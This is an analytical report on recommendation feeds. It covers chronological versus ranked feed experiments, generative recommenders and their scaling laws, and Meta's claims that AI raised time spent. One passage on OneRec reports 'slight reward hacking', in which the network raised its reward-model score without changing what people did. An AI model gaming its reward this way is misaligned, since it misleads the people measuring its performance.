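In experiments of this kind, most people stay on the ranked feed. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) used a model to estimate what would happen if everyone left the ranked feed. They studied how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022.

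The model has two stages. The first determines how many leaders' posts each user sees and from whom, based on how often each leader posts and on what similar users retweeted. The second gives the probability that the user retweets a post they see, based on the previous month's behavior. The researchers fitted the model's six parameters separately for each of 55 months. To simulate a chronological feed, they showed each user only posts from leaders whom that user had retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how often those leaders posted.

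When all users switched, engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user per month, but it rose in about a third of the simulations. That share stayed between 33% and 35% whether 10% or 100% of users switched, so Pisani and colleagues infer that whether engagement rises or falls depends on the month and not on chance within the simulation. In some months, the leaders whom people already retweeted apparently posted enough to make up for the lost recommendations.

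The average decline is in the same direction as the field results, but the simulation leaves out what may be the main cause of those results. It assumes that people see as many posts as before and changes only which accounts get the views. But on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, people without ranking spent less time or saw fewer posts.

The model also favors the chronological feed by assuming that users retweet only leaders they retweeted the month before. When the ranked feed shows a user a new leader, that view therefore produces no retweets. A real user who discovers an account through ranking may retweet it many times, and such discoveries were why some effects persisted at X.

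The simulation is also only a partial test of network-wide effects. Leaders post as much as they did in reality, so the simulation, like individual experiments, omits how authors respond to gaining or losing an audience. Each simulated month starts from the previous month's real retweets, which prevents changes from building up as users influence one another.

Pisani and colleagues also looked for a ranked feed better than the existing one. They halved two parameters, which reduced the advantage of leaders who post constantly and gave less weight to a user's own history and closest peers. This raised engagement by 3.8 retweets per user, more than twice the drop under the chronological feed. Twitter's ranking was apparently far from the maximum on this measure, although Twitter wasn't trying to maximize retweets of politicians and news outlets specifically.

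### Whether the gap has widened

If stronger models extract more engagement, the gap between ranked and chronological feeds should grow as the models improve. At first glance, the published results appear to show this when arranged by date.

| Test | Whom it compared | Length | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Ranking nearly off, against normal feed | 10 days | Time spent | −3% |
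| Facebook, 2020 | Ranking off, against normal feed | 3 months | Time spent | −20% |
| Instagram, 2020 | Ranking off, against normal feed | 3 months | Time spent | −10% |
| Twitter, reported in 2022 | Chronological holdout, against normal feed | Years | Posts seen per day | −38% |
| X, 2023 | Ranking off, for people used to it | 7 weeks | Survey index | −0.06 standard deviations, not significant |
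| X, 2023 | Ranking on, for people used to a chronological feed | 7 weeks | Survey index | +0.14 standard deviations |

Only the two Facebook tests share both a platform and a measure, but they ran for very different lengths of time. Sigerson and colleagues give a curve for daily users in which half the final effect appears after about a month. If time spent follows the same curve, a 3% fall after ten days would eventually grow to about 14.5%, and would average 8.4% over the first three months. The difference in length would then account for almost a third of the gap between the two results, 3% and 20%.

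A better ranking model is only one of several possible causes of the remainder. The 2020 participants were heavy users who had agreed to take part in a study. The pool of posts may have grown between the tests. People in the 2018 test also spent extra time at first searching for something interesting. This probably hid part of the early loss, so the calculation may understate how much that loss would have grown.

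In 2020, the same company tested Facebook and Instagram in the same months, and the effect on one app was twice the effect on the other. A difference that large can arise between tests run at the same time, so it would be a mistake to attribute the higher figure for Twitter to two more years of progress in machine learning.

Twitter's figure also has a different baseline. People in its holdout had stayed on a chronological feed since 2016, so ranking had less chance to influence whom they followed. The Facebook and Instagram participants had used ranked feeds for years and kept the friends and accounts they had added in that time. If those connections preserve some of the benefit of ranking, as the follows at X did, a test that switches ranking off will show a smaller gap than a holdout that never had it. The argument about friend lists in "Is Ranking Good?" implies a larger gap, because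 people who have collected many dull friends under ranking lose more when it is removed. Both effects could occur on the same platform, and no test has measured their relative size.

The results from X can't extend the series either, because they are in standard deviations of a survey index, and converting them to minutes would require knowing how the index relates to time spent. The ranked feed in that test also included posts from accounts that people didn't follow. As platforms add more such posts, switching to a chronological feed of followed accounts increasingly changes which posts people see, as well as their order. An app that consists mostly of recommended videos has no natural chronological version, since the newest videos from everyone would be close to a random selection.

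None of these experiments included an older ranking model, so they can't show whether any competent ranking provides a large benefit or the benefit keeps growing as the models improve. Twitter's holdout could have given a better answer, because the chronological group remained the same while the company's ranking models changed. Measuring the gap between the chronological and ranked groups each year would show whether it grew, but, as with any holdout, not how much of the growth came from the models. To isolate the models' effect, a platform could randomly assign people to a chronological feed, a ranking model from several years ago, or the current model, with the same posts and value function.

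## Generative recommenders and their scaling laws, 2022 to 2026

Tests of generative recommenders compare a new kind of model with the one it replaced, unlike the experiments that switched ranking off. A generative recommender treats a person's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats text, and predicts or generates what comes next. Its builders often publish a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's accuracy to its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. Most of these curves track prediction error or offline accuracy, so they do not directly forecast how much engagement larger models will bring.

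### Turning a history into a sequence

Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, described Meta's version. The company's earlier ranking models used thousands of features, many of them built by hand, such as how often a person had clicked on posts about a given topic. The new model reads the raw record of posts and responses in order:

post 1, response 1, post 2, response 2, …, post n, response n

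If someone finishes a cooking video, skips a football clip and shares a bread recipe, the sequence has six entries: the three posts and the response to each. To rank a candidate, the system adds it to the end, and the model predicts the response that would follow. To retrieve candidates, the model predicts the next post that the person will respond to favorably. The system also inserts slowly changing facts, such as which accounts the person follows, at the times they change. It drops the hand-built counters, because a model that reads the whole history can work out how often someone clicked on cooking videos. Meta's older model could not do this, and it made more errors when given only the new model's inputs.

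The network, called HSTU, is related to the transformer in SASRec. As in Alibaba's Deep Interest Network, it leaves out the softmax that makes attention weights add up to 1, so that ten past cooking videos count for more than one. In a simulation with a changing stream of items, removing the softmax raised the share of cases with the right item in the top ten from 6.2% to 8.9%.

Meta's models grew to 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers a network learns). Nearly all of these must be item embeddings, since the 24 layers of the largest network tested would hold only a few hundred million. Even so, the new ranking model needs 285 times as much computation as the old one. Meta could run it because the system reuses the work of processing a person's history across all the candidate items.

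### Semantic identifiers

A language model picks each word from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, but a large video app has billions of videos and gains more every minute. Many generative recommenders therefore give each item a semantic identifier, a short series of codes, some of which it shares with similar items. TIGER, a 2023 model, introduced semantic identifiers to recommendation.

Kuaishou uses three codes per video, according to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). A network condenses the video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and five of its frames into an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of two videos closer together if they tend to attract the same viewers. The system then sorts all the embeddings into 8,192 clusters, and the number of a video's cluster becomes its first code. To get the second code, the system subtracts the center of that cluster from the embedding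 and sorts what remains into another 8,192 clusters. It repeats this step to get the third.

Suppose a bread video has the embedding (0.9, 0.4), and the nearest center is (1.0, 0.0), in cluster 17. Subtracting the center from the embedding leaves a remainder of (−0.1, 0.4). If the nearest center at the second level is (0.0, 0.5), in cluster 305, the new remainder is (−0.1, −0.1). That remainder might fall in cluster 42 at the third level. The video's identifier is then 17-305-42, and another bread video's might be 17-305-8.

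A video identifier made of three codes allows about 550 billion combinations, although the model chooses from only 8,192 options at each step. A new video also gets its codes before anyone has watched it. However, the model can generate identifiers that belong to no video. After reinforcement learning, more than half of the identifiers OneRec generated were invalid. Adding a reward for valid identifiers brought the valid share to 95% and increased time in the app by 0.13%.

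### One network in place of several stages

A conventional feed, such as Instagram's Explore tab, retrieves candidates, then ranks them with a light model and a heavier one. OneRec replaces these stages with one network. An encoder reads the person's recent videos, the videos they engaged with most, and a compressed record of up to 100,000 older ones. A decoder then generates video identifiers one code at a time. It uses beam search, which keeps the most promising partial identifiers at each step, and produces up to 512 candidates. The network first learns to predict the next video. Reinforcement learning then trains it to favor videos that a reward model scores highly.

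By itself, this network only matched the old pipeline on time spent in the app. In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, that time rose by 0.01% on Kuaishou and 0.06% on its lighter version, Kuaishou Lite, while likes fell by 2.0% and 2.6%. When the reward model also picked the final videos from the network's candidates, time in the app rose by 0.54% and 1.24%. OneRec also cost about a tenth as much to operate as the old pipeline, which gave Kuaishou another reason to switch.

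Fresher results explain part of the gain. At busy times, Kuaishou's old system reused earlier recommendations for some requests, and OneRec took over this traffic, about a quarter of all requests. Compared with a group for which the old system computed every answer afresh, OneRec raised time in the app by only 0.20% on Kuaishou and 0.55% on Kuaishou Lite. More than half of the original gain therefore came from no longer reusing old results, and the old models could also have delivered that part at a higher cost. However, OneRec might have gained more if it had handled every request.

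### What the live tests measured

The largest published gain is Meta's 12.4%. Zhai and colleagues call it an improvement in "topline metrics" in their summary, but in their detailed results it is the increase in one "main engagement event". A "main consumption event" rose by 4.4% in the same test. They don't say what either event is, and neither figure measures total time in the app. The baseline was strong, since hundreds of people had worked on Meta's existing ranking model over several years.

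Gains look much smaller when the metric covers a whole app. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) describes the company's largest single ranking release so far for Reels, its short videos. The release combined faster computation with a new architecture that uses more of each person's history, and it increased sessions on Instagram by 0.15%.

Kuaishou has published the longest series of tests. *OneRec* (2025) describes an early version that raised total watch time by 1.68%. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* compares a redesigned model with its predecessor, which used about 98% of its computation to process the person's history. The redesign cut total computation by 94%. Kuaishou trained versions of the new model with up to 8 billion parameters but deployed one with 1 billion. The company also lengthened the history and trained the model on real user feedback, so the live gain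 doesn't isolate the effect of size.

*GEMs* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the history further, to more than 100,000 actions. It processes the latest 256 in detail, selects the most relevant from the next several thousand, and compresses the rest in advance. *UniFormer* (2026) reports a seven-day test of another large Kuaishou model.

| System | Size | Baseline | Gain in live test |
|---|---|---|---|
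| HSTU, ranking | Up to 1.5 trillion parameters, mostly embeddings | Meta's existing ranking model | Main engagement event 12.4%, main consumption event 4.4% |
| HSTU, retrieval | – | Meta's existing retrieval sources without it | Main engagement event 6.2%, main consumption event 5.0% |
| OneRec, early version | 1 billion | Kuaishou's multi-stage pipeline | Total watch time 1.68% |
| OneRec, later version | 0.9 billion in most experiments | Same pipeline, with reused results | Time in app 0.54%, Lite 1.24% |
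| OneRec, later version | 0.9 billion in most experiments | Same pipeline, all results fresh | Time in app 0.20%, Lite 0.55% |
| OneRec-V2 | 1 billion | OneRec | Time in app 0.47%, Lite 0.74% |
| GEMs | 4 decoder layers | Generative model that reads 256 actions | Time in app 0.13%, Lite 0.17% |
| UniFormer | – | Kuaishou's production system | Time in app 0.10%, Lite 0.26% |

ByteDance, with RankMixer, and YouTube, with PLUM, have also moved to much larger models.

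These are good results by the industry's standards. *CREAD* (2024) puts the typical watch-time gain from a new production algorithm at 0.1% to 0.2%. *KuaiFormer* (2024) calls watch-time gains of 0.13% to 0.41% among the most significant from Kuaishou's retrieval experiments that year. The early OneRec's 1.68% was about ten times a typical gain.

Two features of this literature bias the reported gains in opposite directions. Companies have little reason to publish a paper about a large model that failed its live test, and the winner's curse inflates the measured gains of those that passed. But each new model is compared with the previous winner. OneRec-V2 was tested against OneRec, and then became the baseline in a 24-day test of the system described in *PIT* (2026). A small gain over such a recent baseline could be a large gain over the recommenders of 2016, which nobody includes in these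 tests.

### Two formulas for a scaling law

Zhai and colleagues trained models with amounts of computation that differed by a factor of up to a thousand. They summarized the results with fitted lines, two of which are:

hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195·ln C

normalized entropy = 0.549 − 0.0053·ln C

C is the training computation per day, in units of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the right item was among the model's top 100. Normalized entropy is the model's error in predicting responses, divided by the error from always guessing the average response rate. Both measures vary with the logarithm of C, so ten times the computation raises the hit rate by 4.5 percentage points and lowers normalized entropy by 0.012. Meta's older models stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters.

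The researchers call this a power law, but both lines have a simpler, log-linear form:

P = a·log(N) + b

P is accuracy and N is the model's size or its training computation. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in N adds the same amount to P, however large N gets. That can't be right for a hit rate, which can't exceed 100%, and the true limit is probably much lower because people are not fully predictable.

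Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, proposed a formula with a ceiling. They trained Netflix models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting embeddings and output layers, and kept the data and everything else the same. Their offset power law is:

P(N) = P₀ − (N/N₀)⁻ᵃ

P₀ is the ceiling, and the second term is the gap below it, which shrinks as N grows. The accuracy measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of a score that is 1 when the model ranks the right title first, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third, and so on.

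The two formulas can give nearly the same results for the models a company has trained, then diverge for larger ones. In the example below, the ceiling of 0.604 is Xu and colleagues' estimate, and the other numbers are invented. The gap to the ceiling is 0.1 at 1 million parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, so a is about 0.3. The log-linear column comes from the best straight-line fit to the first four points.

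| Parameters | Offset power law | Log-linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.504 | 0.514 |
| 10 million | 0.554 | 0.543 |
| 100 million | 0.579 | 0.572 |
| 1 billion | 0.592 | 0.600 |
| 10 billion | 0.598 | 0.629 |
| 100 billion | 0.601 | 0.658 |
| 1 trillion | 0.602 | 0.687 |

Up to 1 billion parameters, the two columns differ by at most about 0.01. Beyond that, the log-linear fit predicts that another thousandfold increase in parameters will add 0.086, while the offset law predicts 0.011. If the offset law is right, a company that relied on the log-linear fit would expect about eight times the improvement it would get.

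On the Netflix data, the offset law's typical fitting error was 15% to 62% lower than the log-linear formula's, depending on the task. Some reduction was almost inevitable, because the offset law has three adjustable numbers and the log-linear formula has two. Xu and colleagues compared the formulas on the same models they had used to fit them. Predicting a larger model's accuracy before training it would be a stricter test.

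### Long-term taste and short-term engagement at Netflix

Xu and colleagues fitted the law separately to predictions of long-horizon taste (what someone will enjoy beyond the current visit), short-horizon engagement (which depends on what the person has just been doing), and behavior driven by timing and availability, such as the rush to watch a new release.

| Prediction | Estimated ceiling (MRR) | Cut in fitting error with the offset law | Loss of accuracy when results are 48 hours old |
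|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon taste | 0.311 | 48% | At most 4% |
| Short-horizon engagement | 0.604 | 62% | 41% |
| Timing and availability | 1.075 | 15% | 18% |

The largest models were already close to the ceiling for predicting short-horizon engagement, so Xu and colleagues expect little gain from making them bigger. Long-horizon taste is harder to predict at any model size, but those predictions still had room to improve relative to their low accuracy. If this holds elsewhere, larger models will mostly get better at identifying lasting interests, and less so at predicting the next click. However, the ceilings are estimates that depend on the training data and objective, and the third estimate is above 1, the maximum possible MRR.

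Netflix also ran its 1-billion-parameter model alongside the live service for a week, using requests from a million people who never saw its recommendations. Its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was higher than that of a 2-million-parameter model by 22.5% for long-horizon taste, 11.3% for short-horizon engagement, and 7.4% for timing and availability. These gains fit the scaling curves, but the larger model also had a different training objective and better information about new titles.

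The objective could account for much of the difference. Ordinary training rewards the model for predicting the next title, while the new objective rewards it for predicting any of several later titles, with a weight that halves for every hour of delay. In a separate comparison where the system computed results on request, this change alone improved predictions of long-horizon taste by 19.6% but made the other two kinds of prediction worse. Xu and colleagues mention positive results from several A/B tests of systems that use the model, but give no figures for engagement.

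### The same form with different coefficients

A scaling law would be more useful to engineers if it survived changes to the model. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, tested this at Meta with more than 40 changes to architecture, training method and data. They applied the changes to HSTU, to a click-prediction model called Wukong, and to recommenders built on language models. In nearly every case, the results fitted a power law of the same form:

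Loss = a·Nᵇ·Dᶜ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and b and c are negative, so the loss (the model's prediction error) falls as either N or D grows. The coefficients a, b and c differed from one change to the next, so a change that raises the loss in a small experiment can lower it in a large one. Suppose one model's loss starts at 1.00 and falls by 3% with each doubling of scale, while a modified model's starts at 1.05 and falls by 6%. The modified model's loss is still higher after one doubling (0.987 against 0.970) but lower after two (0.928 against 0.941).

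The researchers saw such a reversal when they added film genres to the input of a recommender built on Meta's language model Llama. The same addition worsened a recommender built on Alibaba's Qwen. The power law no longer fit the smallest Qwen model, which had 0.5 billion parameters, perhaps because the model was too small to use the longer input.

The method trains a model at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale and extrapolates to 100%. If the model and the data shrink together, the five runs use 55% as much compute as one full run. The close fits are weaker evidence about much larger models. The formula has no floor, so it implies that loss would eventually approach zero, but a curve with a floor could look almost the same over a single tenfold range.

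By the "A/B experiments" in their title, Chen, Su and colleagues mean retraining a model with a change and comparing its loss with the original's. They used public logs of advertising clicks and film ratings, not live users. The best change to HSTU raised the share of cases with the right film in the top ten from 35.7% to 36.0%.

### From lower loss to more engagement

Engineers need a way to estimate how much an improvement in loss or hit rate will raise engagement. Zhai and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a fall of 0.001 in normalized entropy generally improves topline metrics by 0.5%. By that rule, ten times the training computation would improve those metrics by about 6%.

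The rule was only a rough guide even for the paper's own launch. Normalized entropy for the main engagement event fell by 0.0137, which implies a gain of about 7%, but the event rose by 12.4%. For the main consumption event, normalized entropy fell by 0.0197, which implies a gain of almost 10%, but the event rose by 4.4%. The event with the larger improvement in prediction therefore had the smaller increase, though the rule may work better for small changes or for other metrics.

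The gap between offline and live gains is wider in the test of GEMs. Offline, the full system found the right video among its top 1,000 candidates 38.2% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a version limited to the latest 256 actions, a relative improvement of 43%. In the live test, where the control was also a generative model limited to 256 actions, time in the app rose by 0.13% on Kuaishou (95% interval 0.07% to 0.19%) and 0.17% on Kuaishou Lite. The live gains may be smaller because other parts of the system can often make up for a video that one model misses, and because people may enjoy the second-best video almost as much. Zhou, Liu and colleagues also plotted performance against model size, but only for recall, the share of right answers found.

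Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said on the July 2026 call that Meta had trained a large model on recommendation data and observed "healthy scaling laws in the process". Li presented this as a research milestone on the way to recommenders built on language models, and did not name the metric. Researchers usually judge this kind of training by its loss, so Li probably meant that loss fell predictably as the model grew. Li's statement is not evidence that people spent more time on Instagram.

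### Live engagement against size and search

Some results from Kuaishou relate live engagement to model size or computation. *OneRec* reports results for two model sizes, each compared with the old pipeline on 1% of traffic. Total watch time rose by 0.57% with 0.1 billion parameters and by 1.21% with 1 billion. The tenfold increase in size added 0.64 percentage points, or about 0.19 per doubling. Two sizes are too few to show whether the gains level off, and the paper gives no margins of error. Further training with a reward model added 0.47 percentage points without making the network larger.

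Time in the app would have risen less than watch time, since people who watch more recommended videos may spend less time on other parts of the app. In the tests of GEMs, UniFormer and the later OneRec, time in the app rose one seventh to two thirds as much as watch time. At those rates, a network ten times as large would add roughly 0.1% to 0.4% to time in the app, or 7 to 30 seconds a day for someone who spends two hours a day on Kuaishou.

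A second set of results comes closer to measuring optimizer strength. *OneRec Technical Report* compares live results when the network generates 32, 128 or 512 candidates for each request. The network stays the same size, but with more candidates it can find videos that score higher. For this experiment, the developers used a single reinforcement learning objective, the predicted chance that a person would properly view a video.

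| Candidates | Time in app, no reinforcement learning | Time in app, with it | Videos viewed, no reinforcement learning | Videos viewed, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.10% | +0.39% | −4.2% | −9.9% |
| 128 | +1.11% | +1.49% | −12.8% | −15.1% |
| 512 | +1.66% | +1.75% | −15.5% | −13.9% |

All figures are changes from the old pipeline. Searching more candidates increased the time people spent, but the second fourfold increase in candidates added less than half as much as the first. With reinforcement learning, the first increase added 1.10 points and the second added 0.26. People also watched many fewer videos and spent longer on each. The developers did not regard this as a clear improvement, so they switched to a broader reward that raised both time in the app and the number of videos viewed.

 

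Putting more computation into reinforcement learning also had limits. Quadrupling the number of candidates the network compared in training, from 128 to 512, raised the gain in app time from 1.49% to 1.82%, but with 2,048 candidates the gain was 1.78%. In another comparison, the developers let the network learn from its own latest output instead of an earlier version's. The predicted chance of a view rose by 5.6%, but the gain in app time rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%, a difference too small to count as significant at Kuaishou. The developers attributed the mismatch to slight reward hacking, meaning that the network had learned to raise its score in ways that did not affect what people did.

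## Meta's claims that AI raised time spent, 2022 to 2026

In the live tests at YouTube and Kuaishou, new recommenders typically raised viewing time or time in the app by less than 2%. Meta has reported much larger increases to investors, from 5% to more than 30%, and has credited AI for many of them. Some of these figures probably come from experiments. Others compare an app's usage with its usage in an earlier period, and Meta often doesn't make clear which kind of figure it is reporting.

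The claims began with Reels, which Instagram launched in 2020 to compete with TikTok. In July 2022 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that time spent on Reels had risen by more than 30% in the quarter, and that watch time in Facebook's Reels player had risen by 15% after Meta launched a large new recommendation model. In April 2023 he said that AI recommendations had increased time on Instagram by more than 24% since Reels began. That is about 8% a year, in a period when Instagram also gained Reels itself as a new format.

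The table lists the main claims. "Asserted" means Meta attributed growth to a cause without describing a comparison that could establish the link. "Probably measured" means Meta tied the figure to particular changes, as companies do when they report a test. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged, partly machine-translated Chinese version of the earnings call, so the exact wording of those claims is less certain.

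| Quarter | App and measure | Increase | Compared with | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | Facebook and Instagram: time on Reels | Over 30% | Apparently the previous quarter | Asserted |
| Q2 2022 | Facebook: watch time in the Reels player | 15% | Before a new model, or without it | Possibly measured |
| Q1 2023 | Instagram: time spent | Over 24% | Before Reels | Asserted |
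| Q3 2023 | Facebook and Instagram: time spent | 7% and 6% | Unclear ("this year") | Unclear |
| Q2 2025 | Facebook and Instagram: time spent | 5% and 6% | Unclear ("this quarter") | Unclear |
| Q3 2025 | Facebook: time spent | 5% | Unclear | Unclear |
| Q3 2025 | Threads: time spent | 10% | Without that quarter's ranking changes | Probably measured |
| Q3 2025 | Instagram: video time | Over 30% | A year earlier | Asserted |
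| Q4 2025 | Facebook: views of unpaid feed and video posts | 7% | Without that quarter's changes | Probably measured |
| Q4 2025 | Threads: time spent | 20% | Without that quarter's changes | Probably measured |
| Q4 2025 | Instagram, US only: Reels watch time | Over 30% | A year earlier | Asserted |
| Q1 2026 | Instagram: time on Reels | 10% | Unclear | Unclear |
| Q2 2026 | Instagram: time spent | "Double digits" | A year earlier | Asserted |
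| Q2 2026 | Facebook: video time | 9% | A year earlier | Asserted, for the US and Canada |
| Q2 2026 | Instagram: sessions | 0.15% | Without one Reels release | Probably measured |
| Q3 2026 | Instagram: time per user | Double digits | A year earlier | Asserted |
| Q3 2026 | Threads: time per user | Over 20% | A year earlier | Asserted |
| Q3 2026 | Instagram: Reels watch time | Over 4% | Without a set of relevance changes | Probably measured |
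| Q3 2026 | Facebook: Reels watch time | 1% | Without a new retrieval system | Probably measured |

The 10% figure for early 2026 comes from Parameter's *Meta says AI boosts Facebook and Instagram engagement* (2026), which describes it as a rise "following" changes to the ranking algorithm. It could be the result of an A/B test, growth since the previous quarter or growth over a year.

### What "led to" can mean

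In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said that better recommendations had "led to 5% more time spent on Facebook in Q3 and 10% on Threads". Threads is Meta's rival to X.

Suppose the average person spends 30 minutes a day on Facebook. If the 5% comes from a holdout, people with the new ranking averaged 31.5 minutes while people with the old ranking averaged 30 over the same weeks. Total use of Facebook might still have fallen that quarter, perhaps because of summer holidays. But if Facebook's average simply rose from 30 minutes to 31.5 and Meta credited the ranking, the 5% includes the effects of everything else that changed. Meta could also have added up the launch gains from separate A/B tests. In the earlier example of fifty launches, adding them up gave 10.5%, but the combined effect was about 3%. At the same ratio, a reported 5% would be an actual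 gain of about 1.4%.

Later in the call, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said that the ranking changes made in that quarter "alone drove" the 10% increase on Threads that Zuckerberg had cited, which sounds like a test result. Li didn't repeat his 5% figure for Facebook, but said that growth in time spent had accelerated on both Facebook and Instagram, and credited "product work" as well as better recommendations. Facebook's 5% could therefore be either a measured effect of AI or overall growth that Zuckerberg attributed to it.

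In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li reported a 7% "lift" in views of Facebook posts and a 20% lift in time on Threads. Engineers generally use "lift" for a difference between a test group and a control group. When turning to the financial results, Li said that comparisons were with the previous year unless otherwise stated. That default makes little sense for the 7%, because changes made in one quarter can't account for a full year's growth. Like the figure from Twitter's holdout, the 7% is based on posts rather than minutes.

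Meta's claims sometimes cover only part of the growth it reports. On the company's July 2026 call, Li said that video time on Facebook had grown 9% worldwide and more than 10% in the US and Canada, "where it was driven by ranking improvements". Li gave no cause for the growth elsewhere. Meta attributed Instagram's double-digit growth "largely" to better recommendations, so an unknown share may have had other causes.

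### Growth rates that do not combine

A year's growth in total time includes time spent by new users. Average daily users of Meta's apps rose 3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to 3.64 billion (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). If users had also spent 10% more time each, total time would have grown by 13.3%. Meta described Instagram's growth in both the second and third quarters of 2026 as "double digits", but the first figure is for total time and the second is for time per user.

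AI can also increase time spent without improving the ranking model. Meta's *2026* (2026), a company post about its use of AI, credits automatic dubbing of videos into other languages with extra time on Instagram. Dubbing increases the number of videos each person can understand.

Time spent on one part of an app can grow much faster than time spent on the whole app. In the third quarter of 2025, video time on Instagram was up more than 30% from a year earlier, while total time on Facebook and Instagram in the US was up by "double digits". If video had made up half of the time spent on Instagram a year earlier and nothing else had changed, a 30% rise in video time would have raised total time on Instagram by 15%.

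The table's quarterly figures for Facebook (5%, 5%, 7% and 9%) cannot be meaningfully compounded into a 29% increase. The two 5% figures are for total time, the 7% is for posts viewed and the 9% is for video. The 9% also covers the year to the second quarter of 2026, so it already includes any lasting effect on video of the changes behind the second 5% and the 7%.

Threads allows a rough check on whether a measured gain lasts. If the changes Meta made in the last quarter of 2025 raised time on Threads by 20%, the growth between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 should include their full effect. Time per user grew by "over 20%" in that year. Unless the true figure was well above 20%, either three more quarters of work on the app added little or some of the first gain disappeared, perhaps as the novelty wore off. The average may also have been lower because newcomers used Threads less than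 established users, or because Meta finished rolling out advertisements there during the year.

### What a gain of 15 basis points implies

Li disclosed in July 2026 that Meta's largest Reels ranking release had raised Instagram sessions by 15 basis points, or 0.15%. This is the smallest number in the table and the most useful for judging what one better model can do. For someone who opens Instagram ten times a day, it means one extra visit every 67 days. Across 2 billion daily users with that habit, it would mean 30 million extra visits a day.

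The number of such releases needed to raise sessions by 10% is:

n = ln(1.10)/ln(1.0015) ≈ 64

This release was the largest so far, so most others must have had smaller effects. If each had an effect of 0.05%, it would take 191 releases, or almost four a week for a year.

That seems hard to reconcile with double-digit growth due "largely" to recommendations, which Li reported on the same call. But the growth was in time spent, and time depends on more than the number of sessions:

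time spent = people × sessions per person × minutes per session

A better feed can lengthen a visit immediately, because the person is already looking at it. It can increase the number of visits only later, if people come to expect something worth opening the app for. If a release added 0.15% to the number of visits and 1% to their length, total time would rise by 1.15%, and nine such releases would raise it by more than 10%. Li said the Reels release did particularly well on time spent but gave no figure, so its effect on minutes was probably larger than 0.15%.

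The number of visits and their length can also move in opposite directions, as they apparently did in Facebook's 2018 test. A release that satisfies people sooner could make visits shorter but more frequent.

According to 东方财富网's account of the next call, changes meant to make Instagram's Reels more relevant raised Reels watch time by over 4%. If Reels took up half of the time people spent on Instagram and every extra minute was new to the app, total time rose by 2%, and five such launches would add 10%. If half of the extra minutes came from other parts of Instagram, adding 10% would take ten launches. The changes included scoring a series of videos together instead of one at a time and adjusting the signals for watch time. Because of that adjustment, some of the gain may have come from a changed objective.

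The figure of 64 is therefore consistent with Meta's claims about time spent, but it makes a single advance in modeling an unlikely cause of the growth. If ranking added 10% to time on Instagram in a year, it probably did so through many launches that each lengthened visits slightly.

### Reasons to believe Meta

Meta can measure small effects that nobody outside the company could detect. If it tests a change on 1% of Instagram's daily users and compares them with another 1%, each group has 20 million people. If the number of visits per person has a standard deviation about equal to its average, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2/20,000,000), or 0.03%. An effect of 0.15% would be almost five times that size. With 20,000 people in each group, the standard error would be 1%, which is too large to detect the same effect.

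Executives also face legal risk if they invent results, because US securities law prohibits false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors. Meta begins its calls by warning that forecasts may turn out wrong, but that warning does not excuse a false claim about a launch's effect in the previous quarter.

The advertising figures are also consistent with a real increase in use. Meta showed 14% more advertisements in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and 10% more in the following year. Li attributed the latest rise to more users, more engagement and changes in how many advertisements people see. Daily users grew by 3%, so each person saw about 7% more advertisements on average. That is less than the growth Meta reported for time per user on Instagram, but it covers all of Meta's apps, and the number of advertisements per minute may have changed.

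### Reasons for caution

Meta can run good tests, but the results it publishes may not be representative. It launches many changes a year and tells investors about a few, most likely those with the best results. Results picked this way tend to overstate the true effect, a bias known as the winner's curse. For the claims in the table, the calls give no margins of error, test lengths or descriptions of the control groups. A phrase as loose as "led to" would also be hard to prove false, even if the evidence behind it were weak.

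Meta has also changed which measure it highlights. For Facebook, it highlighted total time in the second and third quarters of 2025, views of posts in the fourth, video time in the second quarter of 2026 and time on Reels in the third. Video matters more to the business each year, which may explain the change. But a company that can choose a new measure every quarter can usually find one that is rising, and readers can't tell from these figures whether total time on Facebook kept growing at its 2025 rate.

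Meta also needs to show that its spending on AI is paying off. Its shares fell in October 2025 after it warned that costs would grow much faster in 2026 (AM 920 The Answer, *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026*, 2025). On the earnings call that month, Zuckerberg argued that if superintelligence took longer than hoped, Meta could use the extra computers to improve its core business, which could profitably use far more computing power than it had. Claims that AI raises time spent support that argument.

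The need has grown since then. With its first-quarter results, Meta (2026) raised its 2026 capital spending forecast from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. By October the range was $135–145 billion, about twice the 2025 level. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 26% and costs rose 68%, or 36% excluding a legal settlement charge. These financial pressures give Meta a reason to credit AI for growth that had several causes, though they don't make the engagement figures false.

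Lawsuits, however, give Meta some reason not to boast that its algorithms keep people on their phones, and to present extra time as a sign of relevance. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to resolve claims by 48 states about the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, Veiga reports. Meta (2026) had warned in its second-quarter results that further trials over young users might bring material losses. Li called the rise in reshares and time spent after the Reels release a strong indicator of "better content-to-user matching". The rise in reshares gives that reading some support, but time spent would also rise if people found the feed harder to stop using.

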